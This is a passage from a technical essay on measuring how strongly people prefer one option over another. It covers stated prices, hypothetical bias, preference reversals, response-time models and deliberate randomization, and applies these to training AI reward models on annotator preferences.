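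The weak point of the gamble method is its assumption that people weight utilities by probability. If a commuter treats a 90% chance as if it were 80%, then indifference at q = 0.9 means that the bus has a utility of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The researcher would infer 9, halving the gap between the bus and the train. An ordinary dislike of risk is less of a problem in this framework because the utilities already include it, which also makes them the right utilities for predicting risky choices. However, they may not measure how strongly someone prefers the train when nothing is uncertain.

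### Prices for better chatbot answers

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that developers can't determine which model is best overall from comparisons alone, so they used stated prices to train language models. They hired five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, to review more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, the annotators chose the better answer and entered the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one. They published the results as a dataset called CardinalPrefs.

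The annotators said that pricing made each item take roughly 6–10% longer, so in the time needed for 100 priced comparisons they could have made about 6 to 10 more plain ones. That is a small loss if the prices contain real information about strength of preference.

Two examples suggest that the labels contain some information about strength of preference. In one pair, responding to a question about common data structures in computing, the better answer explained several of them, while the worse one was only a spreadsheet error message. The label was 6.34. In the other pair, both answers explained the term "nuclear family", one more formally than the other, and the label was 0.13. Plain comparisons would have recorded each of these as one win.

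To train on prices, Whitfill and Slocum adjust the scores of the two answers until the difference between them matches the stated price w, by minimizing

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²,

where r is the score. A gap that is too large counts as an error just like one that is too small, so a single priced comparison gives a finite estimate, which unanimous choices can't do under the logit rule. They prove that, with accurate prices for every possible pair and quasi-linear utility, training on prices finds the best available model. The proof assumes away most of the practical difficulties.

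### What training on prices changed

The first experiment used two models whose answers differed on only three questions, so that annotators could judge each model as a whole. The annotators compared and priced the answers to each question, then chose between the models. Whitfill and Slocum trained a mixture of the two models on either the choices or the prices and checked which model it favored. Training on choices gives each question equal weight, so it favors whichever model wins two of the three. Training on prices can favor the other model if its single win is worth more than the two losses combined.

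In 401 trials, training on prices picked the annotator's preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on choices alone. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials. The published percentages imply that only prices were right in 32 of these and only choices in 4. In the other 12, the annotator was indifferent between the models, so either pick counted as correct.

This is good evidence that people's prices contain information that their choices don't. But the test was favorable to prices, because the same person set them and chose the model. One person's prices share one scale, and someone who has just priced three improvements may add up those prices. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in pilot studies and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which could make the advantage of prices look larger than it is.

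The second experiment replaced people with a reward model whose scores served as the true utilities. One language model learned from the exact gap between each pair of answers, and another learned only which answer scored higher. The model that learned from gaps ended with a 50% higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after more than 14,000. The two did about equally well on pairs with small gaps, and the first model's advantage grew as the gap widened. Because the simulated prices contained no errors, the result shows how much perfect information about strength could help, and real annotators will provide less accurate information.

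The third experiment trained language models on the annotators' labels. The percentages for the first five measures in the table show how often each trained model favored the answer the annotator preferred. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
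| All pairs, weighted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by Claude's rating of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Prices shifted the training towards the differences that people or Claude considered important, and away from style. But both models were close to chance on ordinary pairs, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these results. The advantage also depended heavily on how strongly training penalized departures from the original model. Across three settings of that penalty, the advantage ranged from about 4 to 28 percentage points when weighted by price, and from about 2 to 18 when weighted by Claude's ratings. At the strictest setting, both models favored the preferred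 answer only 34% of the time.

In another check, a model trained on prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that the prices contain information about strength that the choices lack. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because only one model was trained to predict prices. Even if an annotator picked a random price after each choice, training on those prices would teach a model their typical size and so reduce its squared error. A fairer comparison would include a model trained on the same choices with the prices shuffled among them.

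### One scale for five annotators

Some people give high prices for everything. Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each annotator's prices by the standard deviation of those prices, a measure of how widely they spread. This does no harm with only one annotator, since the unit of utility is arbitrary. But with several, it assumes that the improvements they priced varied as much in value for one annotator as for another.

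Suppose one annotator prices two medical corrections at $10 and $30, while another prices two spelling corrections at $1 and $3. After the division, both annotators' values are 1 and 3, so the better spelling correction counts as much as the better medical one, which is the mistake the prices were supposed to prevent. A developer could reduce the problem by assigning pairs to annotators at random, but this can't show whether a person with high prices cares more about good answers or just uses bigger numbers. Whitfill and Slocum can set this aside because they want to learn the developer's preferences rather than add up those of different people.

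There were also only five annotators, and only one of them priced each pair in the training data. On a small separate set of pairs, the annotators' "congruence" was about 67%. If this means agreement on which answer was better, random guessing would have produced 50%. The annotators also earned bonuses for congruence, which gave them a reason to guess what the others would say instead of reporting their own values. Some of the labels are not prices, because Whitfill and Slocum also tried setting the value of one reference improvement to 1 and asking for the values of the others relative to it.

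They also use the spread of the prices to argue against the logit rule itself. If the rule were right, they write, the prices in the dataset should follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with fairly heavy tails. The actual prices cluster more tightly around the middle and have thinner tails.

This argument is mistaken. In the logit model, the logistic distribution describes the random errors in a person's choices between one pair of options. It doesn't describe how value gaps vary across pairs, which depends on which pairs the researcher collected. The logit rule could hold even if every gap in the dataset were exactly 1. With β = 1, people would then pick the better answer 73% of the time in every pair. To test the rule, a researcher would have to repeat the same comparisons many times and check whether the choice frequencies rise with the stated prices along a logit curve.

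Whitfill and Slocum make a better argument when they point out that people almost unanimously choose an answer that fixes an obvious spelling error, and do the same for one that removes dangerous medical advice. This objection to measuring strength of preference by choice frequencies would hold even if the errors in people's choices were logistic.

### Prices that nobody pays

The annotators never had to pay for a better answer. People often state higher prices when they don't have to pay them, which economists call hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that real payments would be ideal, but say that experiments have often found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. They cite *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues. Across its 83 comparisons from 28 studies, the median ratio of stated to actual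 value was 1.35, but the mean was 2.6 because a few ratios were very high.

Later estimates vary with the goods involved. Schmidt and Bijmolt analyzed 77 studies of consumer goods and found that people overstated their willingness to pay by 21% on average. Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues (2019), in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, included many environmental and health goods, and their pooled estimate put stated values at 1.79 times actual ones. They warn that the hypothetical and real versions of many studies differed in more than whether people had to pay, so some of the gap may have other causes.

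Annotators' exaggeration seems to grow with the price, which was the main conclusion of Murphy and colleagues. This is a more serious problem than overstating every price by the same factor, because dividing by the spread would remove a constant factor. The first two columns below give figures from Murphy and colleagues' fitted model, and the third divides the first by the second.

| Stated value | Stated value ÷ actual value | Implied actual value |
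|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | about 1 | about $10 |
| $21.50 | 1.5 | $14.33 |
| $32.50 | 2 | $16.25 |

The highest stated value in the table is 3.25 times the lowest, but the actual values differ by a factor of only about 1.6. If one annotator's prices followed this pattern, they would greatly exaggerate how much more the annotator cares about big improvements than small ones. But the pattern comes from comparing different studies, so it may not hold for one person pricing many things in a row. The bias seems small at $10 and below, which is some support for using stated prices for minor improvements.

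Schmidt and Bijmolt also found a larger bias for more valuable products. They had predicted this because people can state prices they could not afford.

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, explains that similar average answers with real and hypothetical stakes don't guarantee similar differences between conditions, or vice versa. Several recent studies had found no clear difference between the averages, and some economists took this as a reason to stop paying participants. In one experiment, participants divided five euros between themselves and another person, and gave away about nine percentage points more when the money was hypothetical. Hypothetical stakes also seemed to change the effect of describing the task as giving instead of taking, but in the opposite direction and by a larger amount, though that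 estimate was imprecise. In an experiment on buying yogurt, hypothetical stakes raised purchases by 18 percentage points but changed the effect of a virtual-reality shop by less than a third as much. For CardinalPrefs, the relevant test would be whether real payments change the ratio between two prices, which neither kind of average can show.

Real money may also make people try harder. *Real incentives really matter* (2026) found that hypothetical rewards, even enormous ones, increased people's effort only modestly and far less than real rewards did. Working out an accurate price also takes effort, although the experiments did not involve pricing.

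Researchers have tried to reduce the bias without collecting payments. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) analyzed 131 studies and found that several techniques helped, including persuading people that their answers will have consequences, asking them afterwards how certain they were, and "cheap talk", a short script that warns people about the bias before they answer. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga) found less clear evidence for cheap talk. It examined twelve articles that had tested such scripts and published their wording. Three reported a clear benefit and four had mixed results.

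The format of the question also matters. In one of the meta-analyses, Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a price. In another, Schmidt and Bijmolt found that asking directly about the price was more accurate than inferring it from choices among products with several features. These findings are compatible because a question such as "Would you buy this at $6?" counts as a choice in the first analysis and as a direct question in the second.

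### Income and things people won't price

Even an honest price depends on how much a person values money. Suppose two people both value one answer 10 units of utility more than another. The first person gets 1 unit of utility from a dollar, so they will pay $10 for the better answer. The second is richer and gets only 0.25 units from a dollar, so they will pay $40. Dividing each person's prices by the spread of that person's prices corrects for this, as long as both people priced similar improvements.

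It can't correct for how much more each dollar matters to one person as prices rise. Losing $5,000 may hurt far more than a thousand times as much as losing $5, and nobody can pay more than they have. The price someone would pay to avoid fatal medical advice would then understate how much they value avoiding it, while the price they would pay for a spelling correction would be about right. Hypothetical questions let people name prices above what they have, but they couldn't actually pay those prices. Whitfill and Slocum suggest giving annotators a fixed budget to divide among many improvements. This would force them to consider tradeoffs, but it would also cap every price.

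Some people won't trade at all, like the respondents in the mosquito-control survey who always avoided the option of doing nothing. Others protest against the question by answering zero or an absurdly high number. Such answers can badly distort training because the method squares each error. If an annotator writes $1,000 where the model predicts $0, that one label adds as much squared error as 10,000 labels that are each off by $10.

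### When prices and choices disagree

A person who prefers one option to another should also put a higher price on it. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often break this rule when they evaluate bets. Given a choice between bets such as a 90% chance of £10 and a 25% chance of £40, many people choose the safer one but put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite combination is rare, so the pattern is hard to explain by carelessness alone. It is called preference reversal, and it still occurs when real money is at stake.

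Loomes and Pogrebna tested whether preference reversals reflect people's values or the way researchers ask about them. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017), they measured how much the same participants valued bets in two ways. First, participants repeatedly chose between each bet and various sure amounts, and the researchers inferred the bet's value from the amount at which people switched. Second, participants stated a value under a standard procedure that rewarded truthful answers. Reversals were common with the stated values but largely disappeared with the inferred ones, and the few that remained were small. People also stated higher values for all the bets than their choices implied.

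One explanation is that people focus on money when the question is about money. They may start from the £40 prize and adjust downwards, but not far enough. In a direct choice, they may pay more attention to the chance of winning. Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) explain the pattern in *Preference Reversals* by combining this overpricing with noise in people's evaluations.

Uncertainty about one's own values could produce the same pattern. Nobody could sensibly value the safer bet at more than £10, but someone unsure what the long shot is worth could name anything up to £40, so mistakes can raise its price much further. Loomes and Pogrebna note that probability equivalents might produce the opposite bias for the same reason. If people state what chance of winning £50 would be as good as each bet, the answer can't sensibly exceed 25% for the long shot but can reach 90% for the safer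 bet, so mistakes can overstate the safer bet's value more. A researcher who switches from prices to gambles may thus replace one bias with another.

Whitfill and Slocum's annotators ranked and priced each pair of answers together, so a price could not contradict the choice for the same pair. The reversals still cast doubt on the relative sizes of the prices, because whatever stands out when people think about money could inflate some prices more than others. Inferring each price from repeated choices would reduce this risk but would take many questions per pair instead of one.

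## Response times and designs that create variation

People usually decide faster when the difference in value between two options is larger. Someone who picks an apple over a pear 100 times out of 100 might take half a second each time, or three seconds, and that response time can reveal something about how strongly they prefer the apple, even though their choices are all the same. A researcher can also change the conditions until even a consistent person's choices start to vary.

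### Evidence that builds up to a boundary

Psychologists often explain slow decisions with the drift-diffusion model. While a person compares two options, evidence about which is better builds up, with random fluctuations along the way. The person decides when the total reaches one of two boundaries, +a for the better option or −a for the worse one. The drift, v, is the average speed at which evidence builds up in favor of the better option. In the simplest version, v is the value gap Δ, in units chosen so that the fluctuations have a variance of 1 per second. The probability of picking the better option is then

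p = 1/(1 + exp(−2av)),

and the average decision time is

(a/v) tanh(av).

As av increases from 0, tanh(av) rises from 0 towards 1, and it is above 0.99 when av is 3. For large gaps, the average time is therefore close to a/v, so doubling the gap halves the time. When the gap is zero, the average time is a².

The formula for p is the logit choice model with β = 2a. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a as a measure of caution, because someone who waits for more evidence decides more slowly but more consistently. The table gives the results for a = 2, along with the Fisher information about v from one decision.

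| Gap v | Probability of picking the better option | Average decision time (seconds) | Information from the choice alone | Information from the choice and its time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 1.9 | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.9999999 | 0.5 | 0.000002 | 0.5 |

When the gap grows from 2 to 4, the choices barely change, because the person already picks the better option more than 99.9% of the time. But the average decision time falls from 1.0 to 0.5 seconds, which is easy to measure.

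The last column equals the average decision time, for a simple reason. If a decision takes time T, the part of its log-probability that depends on v is av − v²T/2 when the person picks the better option, and −av − v²T/2 when they pick the worse one. The second derivative with respect to v is −T in both cases, so the Fisher information is the average of T. Setting the first derivative to zero gives the best estimate of the gap from many decisions:

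v = a × (picks of the better option − picks of the worse option) / total decision time.

Twenty identical choices gave an infinite estimate when the researcher had only the choices. If the researcher also knows that those 20 decisions took 20 seconds in total, and a is 2, the estimate is 2, with a standard error of about 0.2.

If the researcher doesn't know a, the formula gives only v/a. This is still enough to compare one person's gaps with each other, as long as the person is equally cautious about every pair. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) build a more general method on the same ratio of average choice to average time in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* and extend it to other models of how people decide.

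### The cost of asking near indifference

Response times also affect the argument for asking questions near the indifference point. These questions provide the most information per answer, but they take the longest to answer. In the table, a decision at indifference provides four times as much information as one with a gap of 2 and takes four times as long. If the researcher records the times, each second of deciding provides the same amount of information, whatever the gap.

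Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this tradeoff in simulations. They estimated the model's parameters for each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated learners that had a fixed total time to identify each person's favorite option. Learners that used both choices and response times made fewer errors than learners that used only choices. A choice-only learner that concentrated on close questions did worst of the three. It started without information about which questions were close, and those questions took up more of its time.

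A recorded response time also includes the time a person spends reading the question and pressing a button. If this adds 0.4 seconds, the totals for gaps of 2 and 4 are 1.4 and 0.9 seconds. A researcher who ignored the delay would conclude that the larger gap was 1.6 times the smaller one instead of twice. For gaps of 20 and 40, the totals would be 0.50 and 0.45 seconds, so response times also flatten out, though at much larger gaps than choices do. In the simulations by Li, Zhang and colleagues, learners that weren't given the delay did about as well as those that were. But they only had to find the favorite option, which is easier than measuring how much more it was valued than the others.

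### What response times prove without a formula

These calculations assume that the drift-diffusion model is correct. In *Time Will Tell* (2021), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove results under weaker assumptions. In their framework, the gap a person perceives between two options varies from one occasion to the next. The person picks whichever option seems better at that moment, and decides faster when the perceived gap is larger. The researcher doesn't need to know exactly how decision time depends on the gap.

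We can't tell from choice frequencies which option a person prefers on average unless we assume something about how the perceived gap varies. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer give the example of someone who chooses between a sure $1 and a one-in-twenty chance of $20, and whose attitude to risk changes from day to day. This person takes the sure dollar 60% of the time. The gamble still has the higher average utility, because on some days they like it far more than the dollar, and when they prefer the dollar it is never by much.

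The researcher could detect this from response times, because the person's fastest decisions would all favor the gamble. In general, if the person has picked one option more often than the other within every time limit, from the shortest to the longest, they prefer that option on average. In the example, neither option is ahead at every limit, so the researcher draws no conclusion instead of the wrong one.

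Response times can also rank the sizes of gaps if the noise is symmetric, meaning that the perceived gap is as likely to be too large by a given amount as too small by that amount. Suppose a person picks A over C in 80 of 100 tries. In about 50 of those tries, the perceived gap was larger than the true gap, and these should be the 50 fastest picks of A. The time of the 50th-fastest pick therefore corresponds to the true gap. Now suppose the same person picks B over C in 90 of 100 tries. If the 50th-fastest pick of B was faster than the 50th-fastest pick of A, then B is further above C than A is, so the person prefers B to A, even though nobody asked them to compare the two.

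The theorem formally covers only people who sometimes pick each option, but the same reasoning works for someone who picks A 100 times out of 100. Their 50th-fastest time is their median time. The researcher can use these median times to rank gaps in value that can't be ranked from unanimous choices alone. Showing that one gap is twice another still requires a formula relating gaps to times.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, tested the method on two datasets in which people had made the same risky choices many times. It correctly predicted 76% and 72% of choices in the pairs they had left out. Standard methods, which assume particular formulas for utility and noise, predicted at most 60% and 59%. The advantage disappeared when the researchers also assumed that noise is the same for every pair and predicted choice frequencies instead.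 The main result is therefore good evidence that response times help rank options, but weaker evidence that they measure the distances between them.

### Comparing people by their response times

Suppose Anne and Bob both choose $40 in two weeks over $25 today, but Anne takes 5 seconds and Bob takes 10. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, argue that Anne is probably more patient, because she seems to have found the later payment more attractive. Bob might also have taken longer because he is slower at everything, more cautious, or using a different strategy.

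Konovalov and Krajbich tested whether such differences hide the signal, using experiments on risk, delayed payments and sharing money. They selected questions on which most participants had made the same choice and ranked the participants by response time. These rankings matched the rankings from the participants' full sets of choices significantly better than chance. Slow choices were also more likely than fast ones to conflict with a person's other choices. The signal is therefore detectable despite differences between people, though a comparison of just two people could easily be wrong.

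*Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times* reports that response times alone gave almost the same estimates of how much people discount delayed payments as their choices did. This works because decisions are slowest near the indifference point, so a researcher can vary the delayed amount and look for the one at which people hesitate most.

Echenique and colleagues combined choices with response times. For each participant in another experiment on delayed payments, they fitted their model to 100 choices and used it to predict 40 others, with an average error rate of 6%. Including response times improved the predictions and made participants look more patient. The better predictions support the estimates of preference strength only indirectly, because the researchers had no independent record of the true differences in value between the options.

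### Response times in AI training

Annotators usually compare each pair of answers only once, so AI developers can't average the response times for each pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a training method for this situation. It first roughly estimates the rewards and the expected response time for each pair, then uses the actual choices and times to correct the reward estimates. Small errors in the rough estimates have little effect on the result.

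Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error in the learned rewards grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, but only polynomially when response times are added. Chen and colleagues achieved a similar improvement by replacing lopsided comparisons with closer ones, whereas response times make the lopsided comparisons more useful.

Both the proof and the experiments assume that annotators follow the drift-diffusion model. In the most realistic experiment, the images came from a real dataset, but an existing reward model supplied the "true" preferences and the drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the response times. The experiments didn't test whether real annotators behave this way, so the results only show how much developers would gain if they did. Long written answers are a particular problem because reading them can take much longer than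 deciding between them.

ResponseRank, developed by Kaufmann and colleagues, makes weaker assumptions. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to produce larger reward gaps for the faster ones. If an annotator took 1.2 seconds to prefer A to B and 2.3 seconds to prefer C to D, the model should score A further above B than C above D. The method never compares one annotator's times with another's, and it uses only the order of the times, so a single very long pause has little effect.

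In simulations, ResponseRank matched the standard logit method with 61–83% as much data. The simulations generated data in three ways and gave annotators different speeds. The advantage was largest when the response times contained no noise and smallest when they came from the drift-diffusion model, which produced the noisiest times. Randomly shuffling the times made the results worse, which confirms that the times helped. A method that assumed a fixed formula linking times to gaps did worse than the standard method because it ignored differences in annotators' speed.

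Kaufmann and colleagues tried the method on real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, and found that the times were not a useful signal of preference strength. The workers had also rated the answers in several categories and written justifications, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the recorded times mostly reflected this extra work. A dataset in which annotators only choose would be a fairer test, though reading time would still be a problem.

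### Making a consistent person vary

Without reliable response times, a researcher can try to make a consistent person's choices vary more. The source of that variation determines what the choice frequencies measure.

The simplest design repeats a question after days or weeks, so that people are less likely to remember their answer. In an experiment that Konovalov and Krajbich studied, 39 people answered the same 138 questions about risk twice in a row and were more likely to reverse the choices they had made slowly. A longer wait between repetitions also gives mood, appetite and circumstances time to change. If someone picks soup over salad on 70% of days, the frequency reflects the average gap between how much they value the two, relative to how much their taste changes from day to day. Someone with the same average gap but steadier tastes would pick soup more often. Repetition also fails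 to measure large gaps, because a person who much prefers soup will pick it every day.

Time pressure can produce mistakes more quickly. In the drift-diffusion model, hurried people settle for less evidence, so the boundary a is lower. If a falls from 2 to 0.5, a person makes about 12 mistakes in 100 choices when the gap is 2, and about 2 when the gap is 4. The researcher can then distinguish these gaps using only the choices. At a gap of 2, each hurried choice provides about 0.1 units of information, compared with 0.005 for an unhurried one. But the unhurried choice provides 1.0 if the researcher also records its response time, so time pressure is worth using mainly when the recorded times are unreliable.

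The mistakes measure the gap relative to the noise in hurried judgments, which is useful only if hurrying doesn't change the gap itself. A shopper with two seconds to choose may look only at the price and consistently pick the cheaper product, even if they would prefer the better one after some thought. An annotator with two seconds to compare two long answers can't read either, so their choices would be close to random however large the gap. Konovalov and Krajbich add that strict time limits may weaken the link between response times and strength of preference, although they still found the link in an experiment with a three-second limit.

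Making the options harder to see creates a different kind of mistake, one that depends on how easily people can tell the options apart. Suppose someone chooses between two envelopes labeled with blurred amounts of money. They may often confuse $3 with $8, because the digits look alike, but rarely confuse $1 with $2, even though the gap between $3 and $8 is five times as large. Blurring a photograph or hiding half of a chatbot's answer has the same weakness unless the differences people value most are also the easiest to notice.

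A researcher can avoid these problems by randomly varying the options by known amounts. Suppose a perfectly consistent person values a concert ticket $32 more than a book. Before each choice, the researcher adds a random bonus between $0 and $100 to the book, with every amount equally likely. The person picks the ticket whenever the bonus is below $32, or about 32% of the time. This frequency measures the gap in dollars because the researcher knows how much variation they added, as in the random-price procedures for measuring willingness to pay. If the bonuses instead followed a logistic distribution centered on zero, with negative bonuses meaning deductions, the person's choices would fit the logit choice model exactly, and the researcher would have set β by choosing the spread of the bonuses.

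The researcher also knows which bonus led to each choice, so just counting how often the person picked the ticket wastes information. With 20 random bonuses, the highest one the person refused and the lowest one they accepted would be about $9.50 apart on average. If the researcher chose each of the 20 bonuses to halve the remaining range, that gap would shrink to less than a hundredth of a cent. For a consistent person, random variation is therefore no more precise than well-chosen questions, and both methods require something valuable that the researcher can add in known amounts.

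### Votes from several annotators

AI developers can also get varied answers by showing the same pair to several people. If 70 out of 100 annotators prefer answer A, the logit choice model with β = 1 converts this into a value gap of 0.85. But each annotator might give the same answer every time they see the pair. The variation then comes entirely from which person the developer asks, and the vote share measures how preferences are distributed among annotators.

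Disagreement between people therefore can't substitute for noise within one person. Suppose we can compare utilities between people, and that the 70 annotators who prefer A value it 1 unit more than B, while the other 30 value B 10 units more than A. On average, B is then valued 2.3 units more than A, even though A wins the vote 70 to 30. Near-unanimity can be just as misleading. Almost everyone may slightly prefer the sharper of two otherwise identical photographs, while people who care intensely about politics split evenly between two parties. From the vote shares alone, we would infer a strong preference about the photographs and none about the parties.

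Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, point out that qualified annotators often disagree because they define the problem differently, interpret the evidence differently or have different values. They train AI judges to predict what share of a population would prefer each answer, instead of only the majority's choice. Predicting this share makes sense for representing disagreement, but the share doesn't measure how strongly any one person prefers an answer. They made their training labels by prompting an AI model to answer as various made-up people, so the vote shares also depended on which people they invented.

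Agreement can still be useful for training. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked the MultiPref comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed, instead of by response time, their reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher than the standard method on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. It matched the standard method's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons. This may be because people agree more when the gap between two answers is larger. The model may also have learned more from labels that other people would share, which would help on a test of which answer is better even if agreement were unrelated to strength of preference.

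Developers can separate disagreement from noise by asking each annotator the same question twice. If 70 people always prefer A and 30 always prefer B, all 100 will repeat their answer. If all 100 people instead pick A with 70% probability, independently each time, about 58 will repeat their answer. A would get about 70% of the votes in both groups.

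## Does randomness in choice track strength of preference?

Asking people the same question twice shows whether their answers vary, but not why. The logit rule assumes that people make errors, and that they make fewer as the difference in value between the options grows. If their answers vary for some other reason, choice frequencies measure something other than that difference. Many economists and psychologists think that inconsistency comes from noise in how people evaluate options, which affects choices most when two options are nearly equal in value. Others argue that people often vary their choices on purpose, because they prefer a mixture of two options to either one alone.

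### Less consistent near indifference

In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked 103 students in Zurich to choose between two lotteries in each of 37 pairs. The students saw each pair four times, with other questions in between. Each lottery had four equally likely payoffs. One pair, for example, had a lottery that paid 10, 10, 90 or 90 points and one that paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. Only three students were consistent on every pair, but in 81% of the 3,811 cases (one per student per pair), the student picked the same lottery all four times. The formula that turns choice frequencies into value gaps would give an infinite gap in each of those cases.

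To test whether people are less consistent when the gap is small, the researchers needed a measure of the gap that didn't come from the inconsistency. Fitting the logit rule to the repeated choices would have been circular, because the rule assumes that inconsistent choices mean small gaps. The researchers therefore added 20 pairs that each student saw only once, estimated each student's attitude to risk from those answers, and used it to calculate the gaps in the other 37 pairs.

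Students were more consistent on pairs with larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.71 across the 37 pairs. They contradicted themselves about half the time on four pairs with small gaps and 1.5% of the time on two pairs with large gaps.

The relation is much weaker for a single person and a single pair, where the estimated gap explained only about 5% of the variation in consistency. Some of that weakness is unavoidable, because four choices give only a crude measure of consistency, and 20 choices a crude measure of someone's attitude to risk. Still, the weak relation means averages over many people are far better evidence about gaps than one person's four answers.

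### People who mix on purpose

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) argue that some variation in choice is deliberate. They gave 80 students in Los Angeles ten pairs of lotteries three times each, with the repetitions far apart and unannounced. As expected, 90% of the students changed their answer to the same pair at least once. Later, the researchers showed seven of the pairs three times in a row and told the students about the repetition beforehand. The students had little time to forget their answer or for their mood to change, yet 71% still gave different answers to the same question.

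When neither lottery was clearly better, the students took a median of 7 seconds to answer the first time and 2 seconds for each of the two repeats. Two seconds is about as long as it takes to move the mouse, so they apparently weren't evaluating the lotteries again. In a questionnaire afterwards, 41 of 52 students who had switched said they had done so deliberately, and most of them mentioned hedging or diversifying. In a separate set of questions, 29% of the students paid about 5 cents at least once to let a coin decide for them.

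Larger stakes did not remove the effect. Half of 26 Caltech students switched answers during three announced repeats of one question, even though they could win up to $45. In similar experiments, 34% of students switched when choosing between payments on different dates, and 42% switched when dividing money among three people.

Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their test assumes a person's utilities don't fluctuate between one question and an immediate repeat. If new noise enters every decision, it could explain these switches too. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept the announced repeats as convincing evidence that some people like to randomize, but add that the announcement may have made students think they were supposed to vary their answers.

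The experimenters paid for one randomly drawn question, so someone who picked A twice and B once had a two-thirds chance of getting A if one of those three questions was drawn. A person who weights utilities by probability would never prefer this mixture to the better of the two lotteries, so it isn't obvious why anyone would want it.

*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) models people who gain from randomizing between options, an idea that goes back to Mark Machina in 1985. In one version, a cautious person is unsure of their own attitude to risk and values each option under whichever attitude makes it worth least. Suppose lottery A is worth $20 under one attitude and $10 under another, while B is worth $10 and $20. The person then values each lottery at $10. A coin flip between them is worth more than $10 under both attitudes, so the person prefers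 it to either lottery.

If people mix their choices to hedge, someone may pick A 70% of the time because a 70–30 mixture is the best hedge. That percentage might rise as A improves, but applying the logit formula to it would not give the difference in value between the two options.

The model also predicts that removing one option can make people less likely to choose another. This can never happen in the models of random error behind the logit rule, so the prediction could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the half-and-half mixture of A and B is worth $15 and the person can also take a sure $12. They will mix A and B, and so pick A half the time. If the experimenter removes B, A is no longer part of a hedge and counts as only $10, so the person always takes the $12 and never picks A.

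### Testing deliberate mixing against noise

Agranov and Ortoleva had also argued that value gaps explain little about who switches and when. In their data, a better predictor was whether a pair was "hard", meaning that neither lottery was clearly better, or "easy". But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that the two lotteries' average payoffs differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs and by at least 15 in the easy ones. The labels therefore largely reflect the size of the gap, and a statistical analysis that includes both can't separate their effects. When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found the usual pattern, with choices less consistent when the gap was smaller.

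The study also tested directly whether inconsistent people were producing the mixture of lotteries they wanted. After the repeated choices, the 103 students saw the 37 pairs again. For each pair, they filled an urn with four balls, each representing one of the two lotteries, and a random draw decided which lottery they got. Someone who wanted a 75% chance of A could put in three A balls, which corresponds to picking A in three of the four earlier choices.

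The students asked for a mixture in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total. The table compares their earlier choices in those cases with what we would expect if they had chosen at random in the proportions they later requested.

| Earlier choices | Observed | Expected from random mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the urn exactly | 15% | 41% |
| Same lottery all four times | 61% | 25% |

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested whether matches outnumbered mismatches. That standard is too strict, because even people who mixed at random in exactly the right proportions would match exactly only 41% of the time in four tries. But the students matched far less often than that, and most of those who asked for a mixture had been perfectly consistent on that pair.

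The two behaviors are still related. Students asked for a mixture in 51% of the cases where they had been inconsistent and 19% of the cases where they had been consistent. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that when two options are nearly equal, people make more mistakes and are also more willing to leave the decision to chance.

A second experiment halved all the payoffs in half of the questions, which should also shrink the gaps. The 225 online participants could choose a free coin flip as a third option, and they did so in 5.5% of the questions with halved payoffs and 4.7% of the others. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small, and some people may just have put less effort into questions that were worth less. That would help explain why coin flips increased more on the easy pairs (from 4.2% to 8.7%) than on the hard ones (from 4.7% to 6.2%), even though the easy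 pairs still had large gaps after the halving.

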